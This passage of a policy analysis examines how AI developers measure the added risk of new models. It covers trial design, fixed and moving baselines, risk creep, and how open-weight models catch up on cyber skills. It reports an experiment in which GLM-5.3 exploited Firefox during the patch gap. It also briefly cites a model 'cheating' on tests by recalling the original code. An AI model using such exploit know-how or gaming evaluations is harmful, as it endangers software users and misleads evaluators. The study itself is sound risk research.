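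The trial's null result has a wide confidence interval. The ratio of success rates with AI to those without it could be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Since 6.6 per cent of the internet group finished the tasks, a ratio of 2.62 would mean that 17 per cent of novices with AI could finish them. The trial therefore does little to rule out a doubling. But it is evidence against a fivefold improvement, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example threshold, for the models, tasks and people tested.

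Vaccaro and colleagues argue that researchers who claim a model is safe should use an equivalence test instead of reporting "no significant difference". Before anyone sees the results, the researchers have to settle the difficult question of how much uplift is acceptable. They then test whether the data rule out anything larger. Hong and colleagues' main result would pass if the limit were three times the control group's success rate and fail if it were two times.

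Researchers also disagree about how strong the evidence of an effect should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of P < 0.005 for new claims, meaning that a result at least as extreme as the one observed would occur less than 0.5 per cent of the time if AI had no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the usual 5 per cent and want a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect that matters, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Under the stricter standard, the cell-culture result among regular attenders, with a P value of 0.025, would not justify a claim that AI helps, but it could still be a good reason to add safeguards while someone runs a larger trial.

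When success is rare, a trial needs many participants under either standard. Suppose 5 per cent of people succeed without AI and 10 per cent succeed with it. By a common approximation, a trial needs about 600 people in each group to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard, and about 980 at the stricter one. Detecting an increase from 5 to 25 per cent at the usual standard takes only about 65 people in each group. Laboratory trials of the present size can therefore detect very large effects but will often miss a doubling of a low success rate.

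### What the control group may use

A control group given "only the internet" may now also see AI output, because search engines put AI-written answers above their results. Hong and colleagues blocked these answers with firewalls. Zhang and colleagues told participants to use a search setting that hides them, but could not rule out that some used AI elsewhere. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, and excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

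*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists contamination of the control group among the main threats to a trial, because it makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose 10 per cent of people succeed without AI and 30 per cent succeed with it. If a quarter of the control group secretly use AI, 15 per cent of that group will succeed, and the measured ratio of success rates will fall from 3 to 2.

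Strict blocking prevents this, but it gives the control group a version of the internet that few attackers still use. Like SaferAI's baseline, this kind of control group shows what AI adds to a world without AI, not what a new model adds to last year's. Suppose novices succeed 5 per cent of the time without AI, 14 per cent with last year's model and 15 per cent with the new one. A trial with a no-AI control will show that the new model triples the success rate, while a trial that uses last year's model as the control will show almost no difference. Both results would be correct, and a company could choose the design that gave the result it preferred.

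Researchers who want existing AI in the baseline should choose the models and give them to everyone in the control group. Leaving on the AI summaries in search results is a poor substitute, because some participants would read them and others would not, and the search company could change them halfway through the trial.

The control group can also lack help that a real attacker would have. Nobody in the laboratory trial could post a question on a forum or write to someone who knew the technique. This restriction would overstate AI's usefulness to an attacker willing to ask other people, but it is fairly realistic for one who must keep the work secret.

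The AI group's tools can change during a study too. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during their eight-week study, and Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 about halfway through theirs. This gave participants the best models available at the time, as attackers would have, but made it harder to tell which model a result applies to. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping model versions fixed, checking that people use the tools assigned to them, and stating which users, tasks and AI systems the findings cover.

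Safeguards also affect how to interpret a trial's results. The laboratory trial used models with their filters removed, which is realistic for an open-weight model but may overstate how much help an attacker could get from a closed one. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the safeguards seem to have made little difference, since about 90 per cent of the participants with AI did not indicate any trouble getting past them.

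### Measuring what a new model adds to existing ones

To measure marginal risk over existing models, a trial needs at least two groups, and a third shows how much AI had already added:

| Group | Tools |
|---|---|
| A | The internet without AI |
| B | The internet and the best existing models that attackers could use |
| C | Everything that group B has, plus the new model |

The difference between C and B is what the new model adds, and the difference between B and A is what existing models had already added. Researchers would assign people to groups at random, give each group the same training and time, and run separate trials for novices and trained people.

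Group C keeps the existing models because attackers would keep them. Reflection AI's participants had to rely on a single model, so that trial measured the effect of replacing Kimi K3 with Beam, whereas marginal risk depends on the effect of adding Beam to what attackers already have. On Reflection AI's benchmarks, Beam was slightly ahead of Kimi K3 on questions about viruses and human pathogens, and well behind on general molecular biology. Someone with both models could use each for the subjects it handles better, or compare their answers to catch mistakes.

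A trial of this kind also avoids a problem that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, which is that people know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they work. When every group has AI, researchers can hide which model is new, as Reflection AI did by giving its two models false names. Researchers could also give group B a second copy of an existing model under the new model's false name, so that both groups appear to have the same choice.

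The main drawback is the number of people needed, because results usually differ less between two good models than between a good model and no model. If 15 per cent of people succeed with existing models and 20 per cent with the new one added, a trial needs about 1,250 people in each group for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks and a specially equipped laboratory for a trial of 153 people.

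Scoring each step of a task instead of only the final result gives researchers more information from the same number of people. In the laboratory trial, it showed differences that the final count did not. But a person who gets further and still fails has not caused harm, so researchers also need evidence that progress on the steps predicts success.

Vaccaro and colleagues raise a similar problem with the harmless tasks that researchers must use as stand-ins for dangerous ones, which would be unethical to test. They suggest accepting a stand-in if results on it explain at least a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks. That is a low bar for a decision about a dangerous model, since up to three-quarters of the variation could come from something the stand-in does not measure.

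## Fixed and moving baselines

The choice of control group can change a trial's result, so a developer has to decide which comparison matters for a release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Chen and Alaga, describes two options. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by including only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it moves whenever someone releases a more dangerous one.

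Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it raises novices' chance of completing some harmful task by more than 5 percentage points. Novices succeed 2 per cent of the time with the tools of 2021, 11 per cent with the best model already available, and 12 per cent with the developer's new model. The new model adds 10 points to the fixed baseline (2021 tools) and 1 point to the moving baseline (the best available model), so the developer would treat it as dangerous only when using the fixed baseline.

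The moving-baseline figures can be added across releases. The earlier model added 9 points and the new one adds 1, for a total rise of 10 points. The fixed-baseline figures are 9 and 10, so adding them would count the first 9 points twice.

Fixed baselines also differ from one another. The weights of Meta's LLaMA models leaked in 2023, so a baseline from that year includes a language model missing from a 2021 baseline. Freezing all technology at a past date also differs from removing only the AI. If a laboratory kit first sold in 2024 makes a task easier, an evaluator who uses 2021 tools as the baseline will count the kit's contribution as the AI model's, which wouldn't happen with a baseline of today's tools without AI.

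A moving baseline also depends on which models a company counts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that "existing" systems might include the company's own models or only its competitors'. If they include its own, this year's assessment leaves out any risk the company added last year. It is also unclear whether a company should count models it expects competitors to release. If it did, every company could behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

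### How developers word the comparison

Readers usually have to infer a developer's baseline from the wording of its thresholds. The wording for the six developers in the table comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and three comparisons of company policies: GovAI's study, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the research organisation METR, and *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum.

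| Developer and date of text | What it compares a model with | Baseline implied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | For biology, the tools available in 2021 | Fixed |
| Anthropic, as described in June 2025 | The world of 2023, before counting safeguards | Fixed |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | For weapons, a "baseline without generative AI" | Pre-AI, with no date |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools, including open-weight models | Moving |
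| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research or existing tools, "such as internet search" | Unclear |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without "this particular model" | Moving |
| Meta, April 2026 | Not named in the definition of the threshold | Unclear |

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Several of the companies also have clauses that let them lower their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker, so a fixed baseline for judging a model does not guarantee fixed safeguards.

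OpenAI uses a baseline at two stages. The first is when it decides which kinds of risk to track. One of its five criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not cause it at the same scale and cost with existing tools and no frontier AI. This is a pre-AI baseline because it excludes frontier AI. However, the framework gives tools "available as of 2021" only as an example, so OpenAI has not committed to that year. It is also unclear whether a small open-weight model that anyone can run in 2026 counts as frontier AI or as an existing tool.

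When OpenAI judges individual models at the second stage, its "High" threshold for biology does name a baseline year. A model crosses it if, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. The High threshold for AI research compares a model's effect with the work of OpenAI's own researchers in 2024, a fixed baseline that already includes some modern AI. A model can reach the High threshold for cybersecurity by removing "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks. If last year's model already removed a bottleneck, a reader could argue that the bottleneck no longer exists, so this year's model can't remove it.

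A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold. The threshold involves no comparison with a baseline, so other companies' releases can't change what it requires. But OpenAI also defines Critical capabilities in general as creating a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent", and Astra would be a precedent for later models like it.

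These reference years may change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a new requirement for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system poses acceptable risk. A safety case covers the level of risk as well as the increase, but a company could still build a moving baseline into its definition of acceptable risk.

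OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, has a different ambiguity. Its lowest tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons includes models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", but gives no date for this comparison. The next tier compares models with the tools available in 2021. A model that helped novices far more than the 2021 tools did, but little more than today's search engines do with their AI-written answers, would fit both tiers. The sensible reading is that the higher tier applies, but the wording leaves this unclear.

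Under the test in Meta's 2025 framework, which the company has since changed, a model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. This is a very lenient moving baseline. If two companies released equally capable models on the same day, neither would uniquely enable the scenario, so both would stay below the threshold even if no attacker could have succeeded the day before.

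In April 2026 Meta replaced this framework with one that Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called "significantly updated and more rigorous". The new test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to carrying out a catastrophic scenario. A model can do that even if a competitor's model could do the same, so the new wording should cover more models. But Meta now defines its weapons thresholds by the "level of uplift" a model provides, without naming a baseline for that uplift.

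Microsoft's wording is the clearest commitment to a moving baseline, because it names "currently available open-weights models". It does not name competitors' closed models, though these may count as tools. The comparison is only one part of a wider assessment, so a small increase over the baseline would not automatically clear a model. Amazon's example of internet search suggests a pre-AI baseline, but GovAI notes that "existing tools" might include other models. Undated wording like this covers more AI as new models are released, even if the company never edits it.

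### How small increases accumulate

With a moving baseline, developers judge each new model against a world that already includes the earlier ones. This can lead to what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", in which several models each add too little risk to cross any threshold but together raise it a great deal.

Suppose ten successive releases each raise the risk of an attack by 10 per cent over the level after the previous release. The risk is then 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start, although no single increase looks large. The increases also grow in absolute terms, from 10 per cent of the original risk for the first release to about 24 per cent for the tenth, because each release starts from a higher level.

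A developer can get past any limit on the increase in risk per release by taking smaller steps. A model that doubled the risk would break a 10 per cent limit, but eight releases that each raised it by about 9 per cent would reach the same level without breaking the limit. Halving the limit would only require about twice as many releases.

This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that updates its models often will take small steps anyway. OpenAI gave more frequent releases as one reason for revising its framework in 2025. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training, tools or form of release. This would catch a change that someone recognised as material, but a series of smaller changes could still go unnoticed unless the developer also compared the latest version with one from several releases ago.

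The figure of 2.6 illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate of what has happened. Ten models that all give the same help raise the risk once, not ten times. If the original risk was one in a billion, multiplying it by 2.6 still leaves it very small. Growth must eventually slow because the chance that an attack succeeds can't exceed 100 per cent. Defenders may also improve faster than attackers. But developers who compare each model only with the previous one would not find out whether any of this was true.

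A similar problem arises if several developers each treat the others as part of the baseline. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes three hypothetical developers racing to build an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has an independent 80 per cent chance of building one, and only a 10 per cent chance of having made it safe enough by then. On these assumptions, the chance of disaster is about 89 per cent. If one developer dropped out, it would be about 86 per cent, so each can say that it adds only about 3 percentage points. Together, the three developers account for about 9 points of the risk, and no developer counts the other 80 or so as its own.

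The probabilities are invented, and a reader who thinks disaster is unlikely can reject them, but the problem remains for any harm that several suppliers could each make nearly certain. In the earlier example of the novices, the increases do add up to the total, because each model is compared only with those that came before it.

### The case for a moving baseline

A fixed baseline attributes to a new model some risk that would remain even if the developer withheld the model. The novices in the example would still have an 11 per cent chance of success without the new model, so withholding it would prevent 1 percentage point of risk, not the 10 attributed to it under the fixed baseline. If the developer instead released it with strict safeguards, honest users would face more refusals while attackers could keep using the older model.

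The burden may also fall only on careful developers. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a fixed standard could handicap a company whose competitors use weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to keep to one without industry-wide or international rules. The Forum's members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which would bear that burden. Their interest is a reason to question how large the handicap would be, but withholding a model that attackers can easily replace would still prevent little harm.

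The Forum also objects that a standard frozen in 2023 ignores how threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. A fixed threshold also becomes less informative once every leading model helps novices far more than the tools of 2021 did, because all of the models are then above it, whether they are slightly or much more dangerous. A developer would need higher thresholds or a second, more recent baseline to tell them apart.

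These arguments are strongest for one developer acting alone. If the 11 per cent comes from closed models, their developers could lower the baseline by tightening their safeguards. A regulator with power over all of them could then remove most of the 10 points, so the fixed-baseline figure is more useful to that regulator.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released. An attacker who has one today will still have it next year, so these models are the most dependable part of a moving baseline, but each addition to that baseline is permanent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk from AI. It accepts that comparing a new model with other models can be useful, but says the decision to release an open-weight model must not depend on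 a comparison with the previous open-weight release.

For some risks, a pre-AI baseline leaves nothing to subtract. If an AI system escaped human control and caused harm by itself, there would be no equivalent harm in a world without AI, as Murray and colleagues note, so the whole risk counts as marginal. A moving baseline would subtract any part of that risk that existing AI systems already create.

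### Keeping track of the total

The simplest remedy is to publish both figures. In the example, the developer would report that its model adds 10 points to what novices could do without AI and 1 point to what they can do with existing models. A three-group trial would supply both numbers. Publishing them would let outsiders see the total risk rise, but would not by itself stop the increase. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers say which baseline they use and disclose more about the factors that affect risk. They also want developers to be ready to reduce the combined risk from AI by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

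A cap on total risk, if enforced, would keep risk from rising indefinitely as the baseline moves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives the example of aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. That limit stays the same even if other aircraft become more dangerous.

Setting such a cap for AI requires a figure for acceptable risk, which companies have been slow to provide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies on how well they defined the risk they would tolerate, and all scored below 25 per cent. Even with a good estimate of the total risk, someone would have to decide which developers must stop when it reaches the cap. If the cap restricted only new releases, the last developer would be blocked for adding 1 point, while those who had added the other 9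 kept selling their models. Requiring every developer to tighten its safeguards would be fairer, but it would not work on open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Another option is to limit how fast the risk may rise. An annual limit covers all the releases in a year, so a developer gains nothing by splitting one release into several. The limit has to cover the whole industry. If each of six developers could raise the risk by 10 per cent a year over the level left by the others, the total could grow by 77 per cent a year. Even an industry-wide limit of 10 per cent a year would let the risk double in a little over seven years. A rate limit gives defenders time to prepare but sets no point at which the growth must end.

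European transport regulation has a stricter rule, which GovAI mentions as a precedent for marginal risk. Under this rule, called GAMAB (from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"), a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Each improvement becomes the standard for the next system, so the baseline moves only towards safety. GAMAB in effect allows no increase in risk from any release, so a developer cannot get round it by splitting a large increase into smaller ones.

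GAMAB is easier to apply to railways than to AI. When a new signalling system replaces an old one and is at least as safe, the risk to passengers does not rise. A new AI model usually joins the existing models instead of replacing them, so the rule could mean two things. If it only compares the new model with existing ones, a company could release a copy of the most dangerous model available, even if the copy reached attackers who had never used the original. If it limits total risk, it would forbid any release that gave attackers even slightly more help, unless better defences made up for it.

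The Frontier Model Forum suggests a related approach, in which developers commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current norm and share enough information about their safeguards to support that commitment. This would prevent standards from slipping. But if safeguards stopped the same share of attackers each year while models became more capable, the attackers who got through would get more help and the risk would still rise.

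A ban on worsening would also have to allow some margin, such as 2 percentage points, because no trial can show that a model adds exactly nothing. Five models in a row that each used the full margin would add 10 points, the same increase that made the novices' model dangerous against a fixed baseline. A regulator could detect this by comparing each new model with a fixed reference as well as with the model before it.

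## How the baseline shifts as capabilities spread

The marginal risk of releasing a model depends partly on when attackers could get the same skill elsewhere. Suppose a developer has a model with a dangerous skill, and a rival will make an equally capable model available to everyone in six months. If the developer releases its model today, attackers get the skill six months earlier. The release therefore adds about six months of harm rather than a permanent increase.

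### The area between two curves

Imagine a graph with time along the bottom and expected harm per month up the side. One curve shows the harm if the developer releases the model now, and the other shows the harm if it doesn't. The marginal harm of the release is the area between them:

*Marginal harm = the sum, over all months, of (harm with the release − harm without it)*

Suppose one kind of attack causes $10 million of damage a month, and would cause $14 million if attackers had a certain AI skill. If a developer releases a model with that skill, damage rises to $14 million at once. If it doesn't, damage rises to $14 million in month seven, when a rival's model offers the same skill. The release therefore adds $4 million a month for six months, or $24 million in total. If nobody else would ever have offered the skill, the release would add $240 million in the first five years, and more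 after that.

In practice attackers adopt a new tool gradually, so the curves would slope. The answer stays the same if they would adopt the rival's model at the same pace, because damage then reaches every level six months earlier with the release than without it. The area between the curves is still the delay multiplied by the eventual rise, or 6 × $4 million.

This calculation assumes the release doesn't change the rival's date. If the release would help rivals copy the skill, they would take longer than six months without the release, and the true figure is higher than $24 million. Some harms also outlast the period of extra risk. A skill that adds 0.1 percentage points a month to the chance of a catastrophe adds about 0.6 points in six months, and the damage from a catastrophe in that time would be permanent.

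A delay prevents more damage if defenders use it to fix flaws. Suppose defenders with the skill need six months to fix enough flaws to cut the extra damage from $4 million to $1 million a month. The table shows the extra damage per month in three cases.

| What the developer and defenders do | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer releases the model to everyone now | $4 million | $1 million | $1 million |
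| Developer withholds it from everyone | $0 | $4 million | $1 million |
| Developer gives it only to defenders | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

An immediate release causes $30 million of extra damage over the first year. Withholding the model from everyone for six months only postpones the worst six months, and the first-year total is still $24 million, so the immediate release adds $6 million by comparison. If defenders get the model during those six months, the total is $6 million, and the immediate release adds $24 million. The same delay therefore prevents four times as much damage when defenders can use the model.

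### How long the lag is

Researchers usually estimate a diffusion lag by finding the older closed model that a new open-weight model matches and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists several of its own estimates in *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In the same month, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, matched one open-weight model to older closed ones in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*.

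| Estimate | Skills | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, for models of January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |

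Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in cyber skills than in general, while CAISI's suggest the opposite. The figures differ partly because each organisation uses its own tests. Epoch AI's general figure comes from its Capabilities Index, which combines many kinds of skill in one score. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

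The two ends of AISI's range come from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each requiring a specific skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, and its final result was about the same as that of Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also couldn't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

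Lags can differ even between two steps of the same attack. Zhipu AI compared GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, with Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June 2026. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company's own results show that GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on a benchmark of finding flaws (84.5 against 83.8 per cent) but far lower on one of exploiting them (54.4 against 78 per cent).

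Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. The public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from how the models were hosted, since people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, some of which serve degraded versions of the models. If the whole correction applied to cyber skills, AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months would become roughly 8 to 14, but nobody has shown that it does.

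The figures also give the lag only for the day an open-weight model comes out. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so attackers are usually further behind than the published number.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. It measured the lag and found that it shrank between 2025 and mid-2026.

### Falling prices

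A skill also spreads as it gets cheaper to use. An attacker who can't afford to run a model gains little from being able to download it, so a fall in the price of running it can bring in new attackers long after the release.

AISI compared costs at the developers' advertised prices. One full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than the others. But on the short tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, it cost $0.28 per task, about 45 times less than the $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

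Cheap attempts matter most when an attacker can make up for low skill by trying again. For $1,000, an attacker could run the network attack about 12 times with either Opus model or about 840 times with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A fraudster who expects to make $50 from each victim would lose money at $85 a run but profit at $1.19, if the cheaper model could do the job.

A skill arrives in open-weight models first, and later in ones that run on hardware an individual can afford. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the leading models within a year. An attacker with such a model no longer needs a hosting company, which could keep records or close the account. A developer estimating when others will offer a skill therefore has to decide whether to count any open-weight model or only those that a criminal can run at home.

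### Mythos Preview and the claim that small models could match it

Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it can be to tell when a skill has become available elsewhere. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Instead of offering it to the public, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, in which selected companies use the model to find and fix flaws in critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In terms of the example, Anthropic gave the model only to defenders.

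Within days, AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, argued that much of this ability was already widely available. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took two of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, isolated the relevant code and showed it to small, cheap models. All eight models he tested on a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system recognised it, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (word fragments). The eight included Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which is not open-weight. Results varied on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. One open-weight model worked out the whole problem and another got part of the way.

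If small models could do what Mythos did, withholding Mythos would protect nobody. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a writer with a background in penetration testing, argued that AISLE had made the task much easier for the models, because they did not have to search a large program and the question about OpenBSD hinted at where the problem lay. When Semgrep gave several models the files containing the two flaws and simply asked them to find vulnerabilities, none found either flaw. The essay also noted that AISLE had a commercial interest in the claim that Mythos is overrated.

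Both sides were partly right. Semgrep's test included leading closed models such as Opus 4.6, so it shows that the task was hard but not that open-weight models were especially bad at it. AISLE answered part of the objection in *System Over Model*, which reported that a simple scanning program, using models as small as the cheapest in the first test, repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look. The essay pointed out that this follow-up did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw.

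False alarms are a bigger problem for AISLE's claim, because a model that flags both the flawed and the corrected code doesn't save a searcher much work. After a reader's challenge, Fort showed six of the models the corrected FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one model correctly identified the flaw as fixed every time, and three reported a flaw every time.

Fort also acknowledged that he had not tested whether the models could build a working exploit, the task at which Mythos stood out. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs and tests whether it can turn the flaw into an attack. According to the forum essay, Mythos Preview took full control with 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5, which was publicly available, did so with one or two.

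No open-weight model came close in the first months. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same 41 flaws. Kimi K3 did not take full control with any of them, while the best models did so with 20 on average. Three and a half months after Anthropic's announcement, the early claim was still wrong about exploits, although roughly right about recognising simple flaws.

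### GLM-5.3

The baseline changed in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The company used that time to test the model with selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how it then put the weights online under a licence that lets anyone use them. The model has 320 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary home computer, so most attackers would have to rent computing power.

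CAISI and Anthropic both tested the model. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the best American models. Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, with 410 attempts each. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. These are success rates of 12 and 14 per cent, and chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. (A count of flaws that a model exploits at least once gives higher numbers than a count of successful attempts, so the 56 need not conflict with the earlier 16 to 18 out of 41.)

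Anthropic sells closed models and argues for government testing of powerful open-weight ones, so it had a reason to present GLM-5.3 as dangerous. But it had no commercial reason to show that a free model almost matched its own, and it said its findings broadly agreed with CAISI's.

On this benchmark, the skill went from a restricted model to a free download in just under five months. According to the forum essay, the policy analyst Dean Ball had predicted that other countries would have models like Mythos "within a year or two". The speed may be partly because Zhipu AI had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks during training. Anthropic said it had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking and that the skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. A company that is catching up can focus on one skill that a leader has shown to be possible, and close that gap sooner than others.

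Other tests put GLM-5.3 further behind closed models. Epoch AI estimates that it trails them by 6 to 7 months, which puts it level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular gave it 13 scenarios based on real incidents, each requiring it to plan and carry out an attack through several dependent stages. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In separate tests, leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 scenarios and 12 of 12, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models since GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3.

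Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. Comparing a program with a remembered clean copy is much easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code, so results like these may overstate what the model could do to a company's private software. But closed models also do this, so memory inflates both sides of the comparison between open and closed models.

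GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos Preview at turning a browser flaw into an exploit, but well behind the best closed models at conducting a long attack alone. A skilled group that can run its own operations but can't write browser exploits gained a lot in August, more than a novice who needs help with every stage.

### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Benchmarks use old flaws, but an attacker needs one that still works. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on current versions of the Firefox browser. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. During this interval, called the patch gap, every user still has the flaw that the fix reveals.

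For each version, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when that version came out. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each time producing a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. For the most recent versions, the flaw that the fix revealed was not enough, so the model combined it with an unpublished one. Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it on 27 October.

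Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. That is about $17,000 for each of the six exploits. An attacker starting from nothing would pay closer to $17,000 each for the first exploits and closer to $1,000 each for later ones. The team aimed to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but few such hackers have $100,000 to spend on preparation.

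Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Google Chrome, which failed. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might still succeed. Kumari reports that Anthropic got a Chrome exploit from a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, for $20.40 and 20 minutes of a researcher's time. But the researcher had given the model public information about two known flaws, which made the task much easier than attacking the current version of the browser.

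The experiment had no comparison group, so it doesn't measure how much GLM-5.3 adds. Ament and colleagues say that exploiting the patch gap used to require much time and expertise, or special access to a leading model, and other results support this. On an Anthropic benchmark that tests whether models can take control of programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 of 100 tasks and its predecessor, GLM-5.2, in none. A skilled exploit writer could presumably have attacked some of the six Firefox versions without AI, but nobody has measured how many or at what cost.

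The result also complicates the idea that a delay helps defenders. When they repair a flaw in an open-source program, attackers can see it while users wait for the update. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to release. Otherwise, when defenders use a restricted model to find and fix thousands of flaws, each fix gives a clue to anyone with an open-weight model.

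### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

A few weeks after the GLM-5.3 weights came out, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos, that anyone had been able to download it for over a month, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought an open Mythos would have caused more security incidents, but that it would have accelerated existing trends rather than created a new order of risk.

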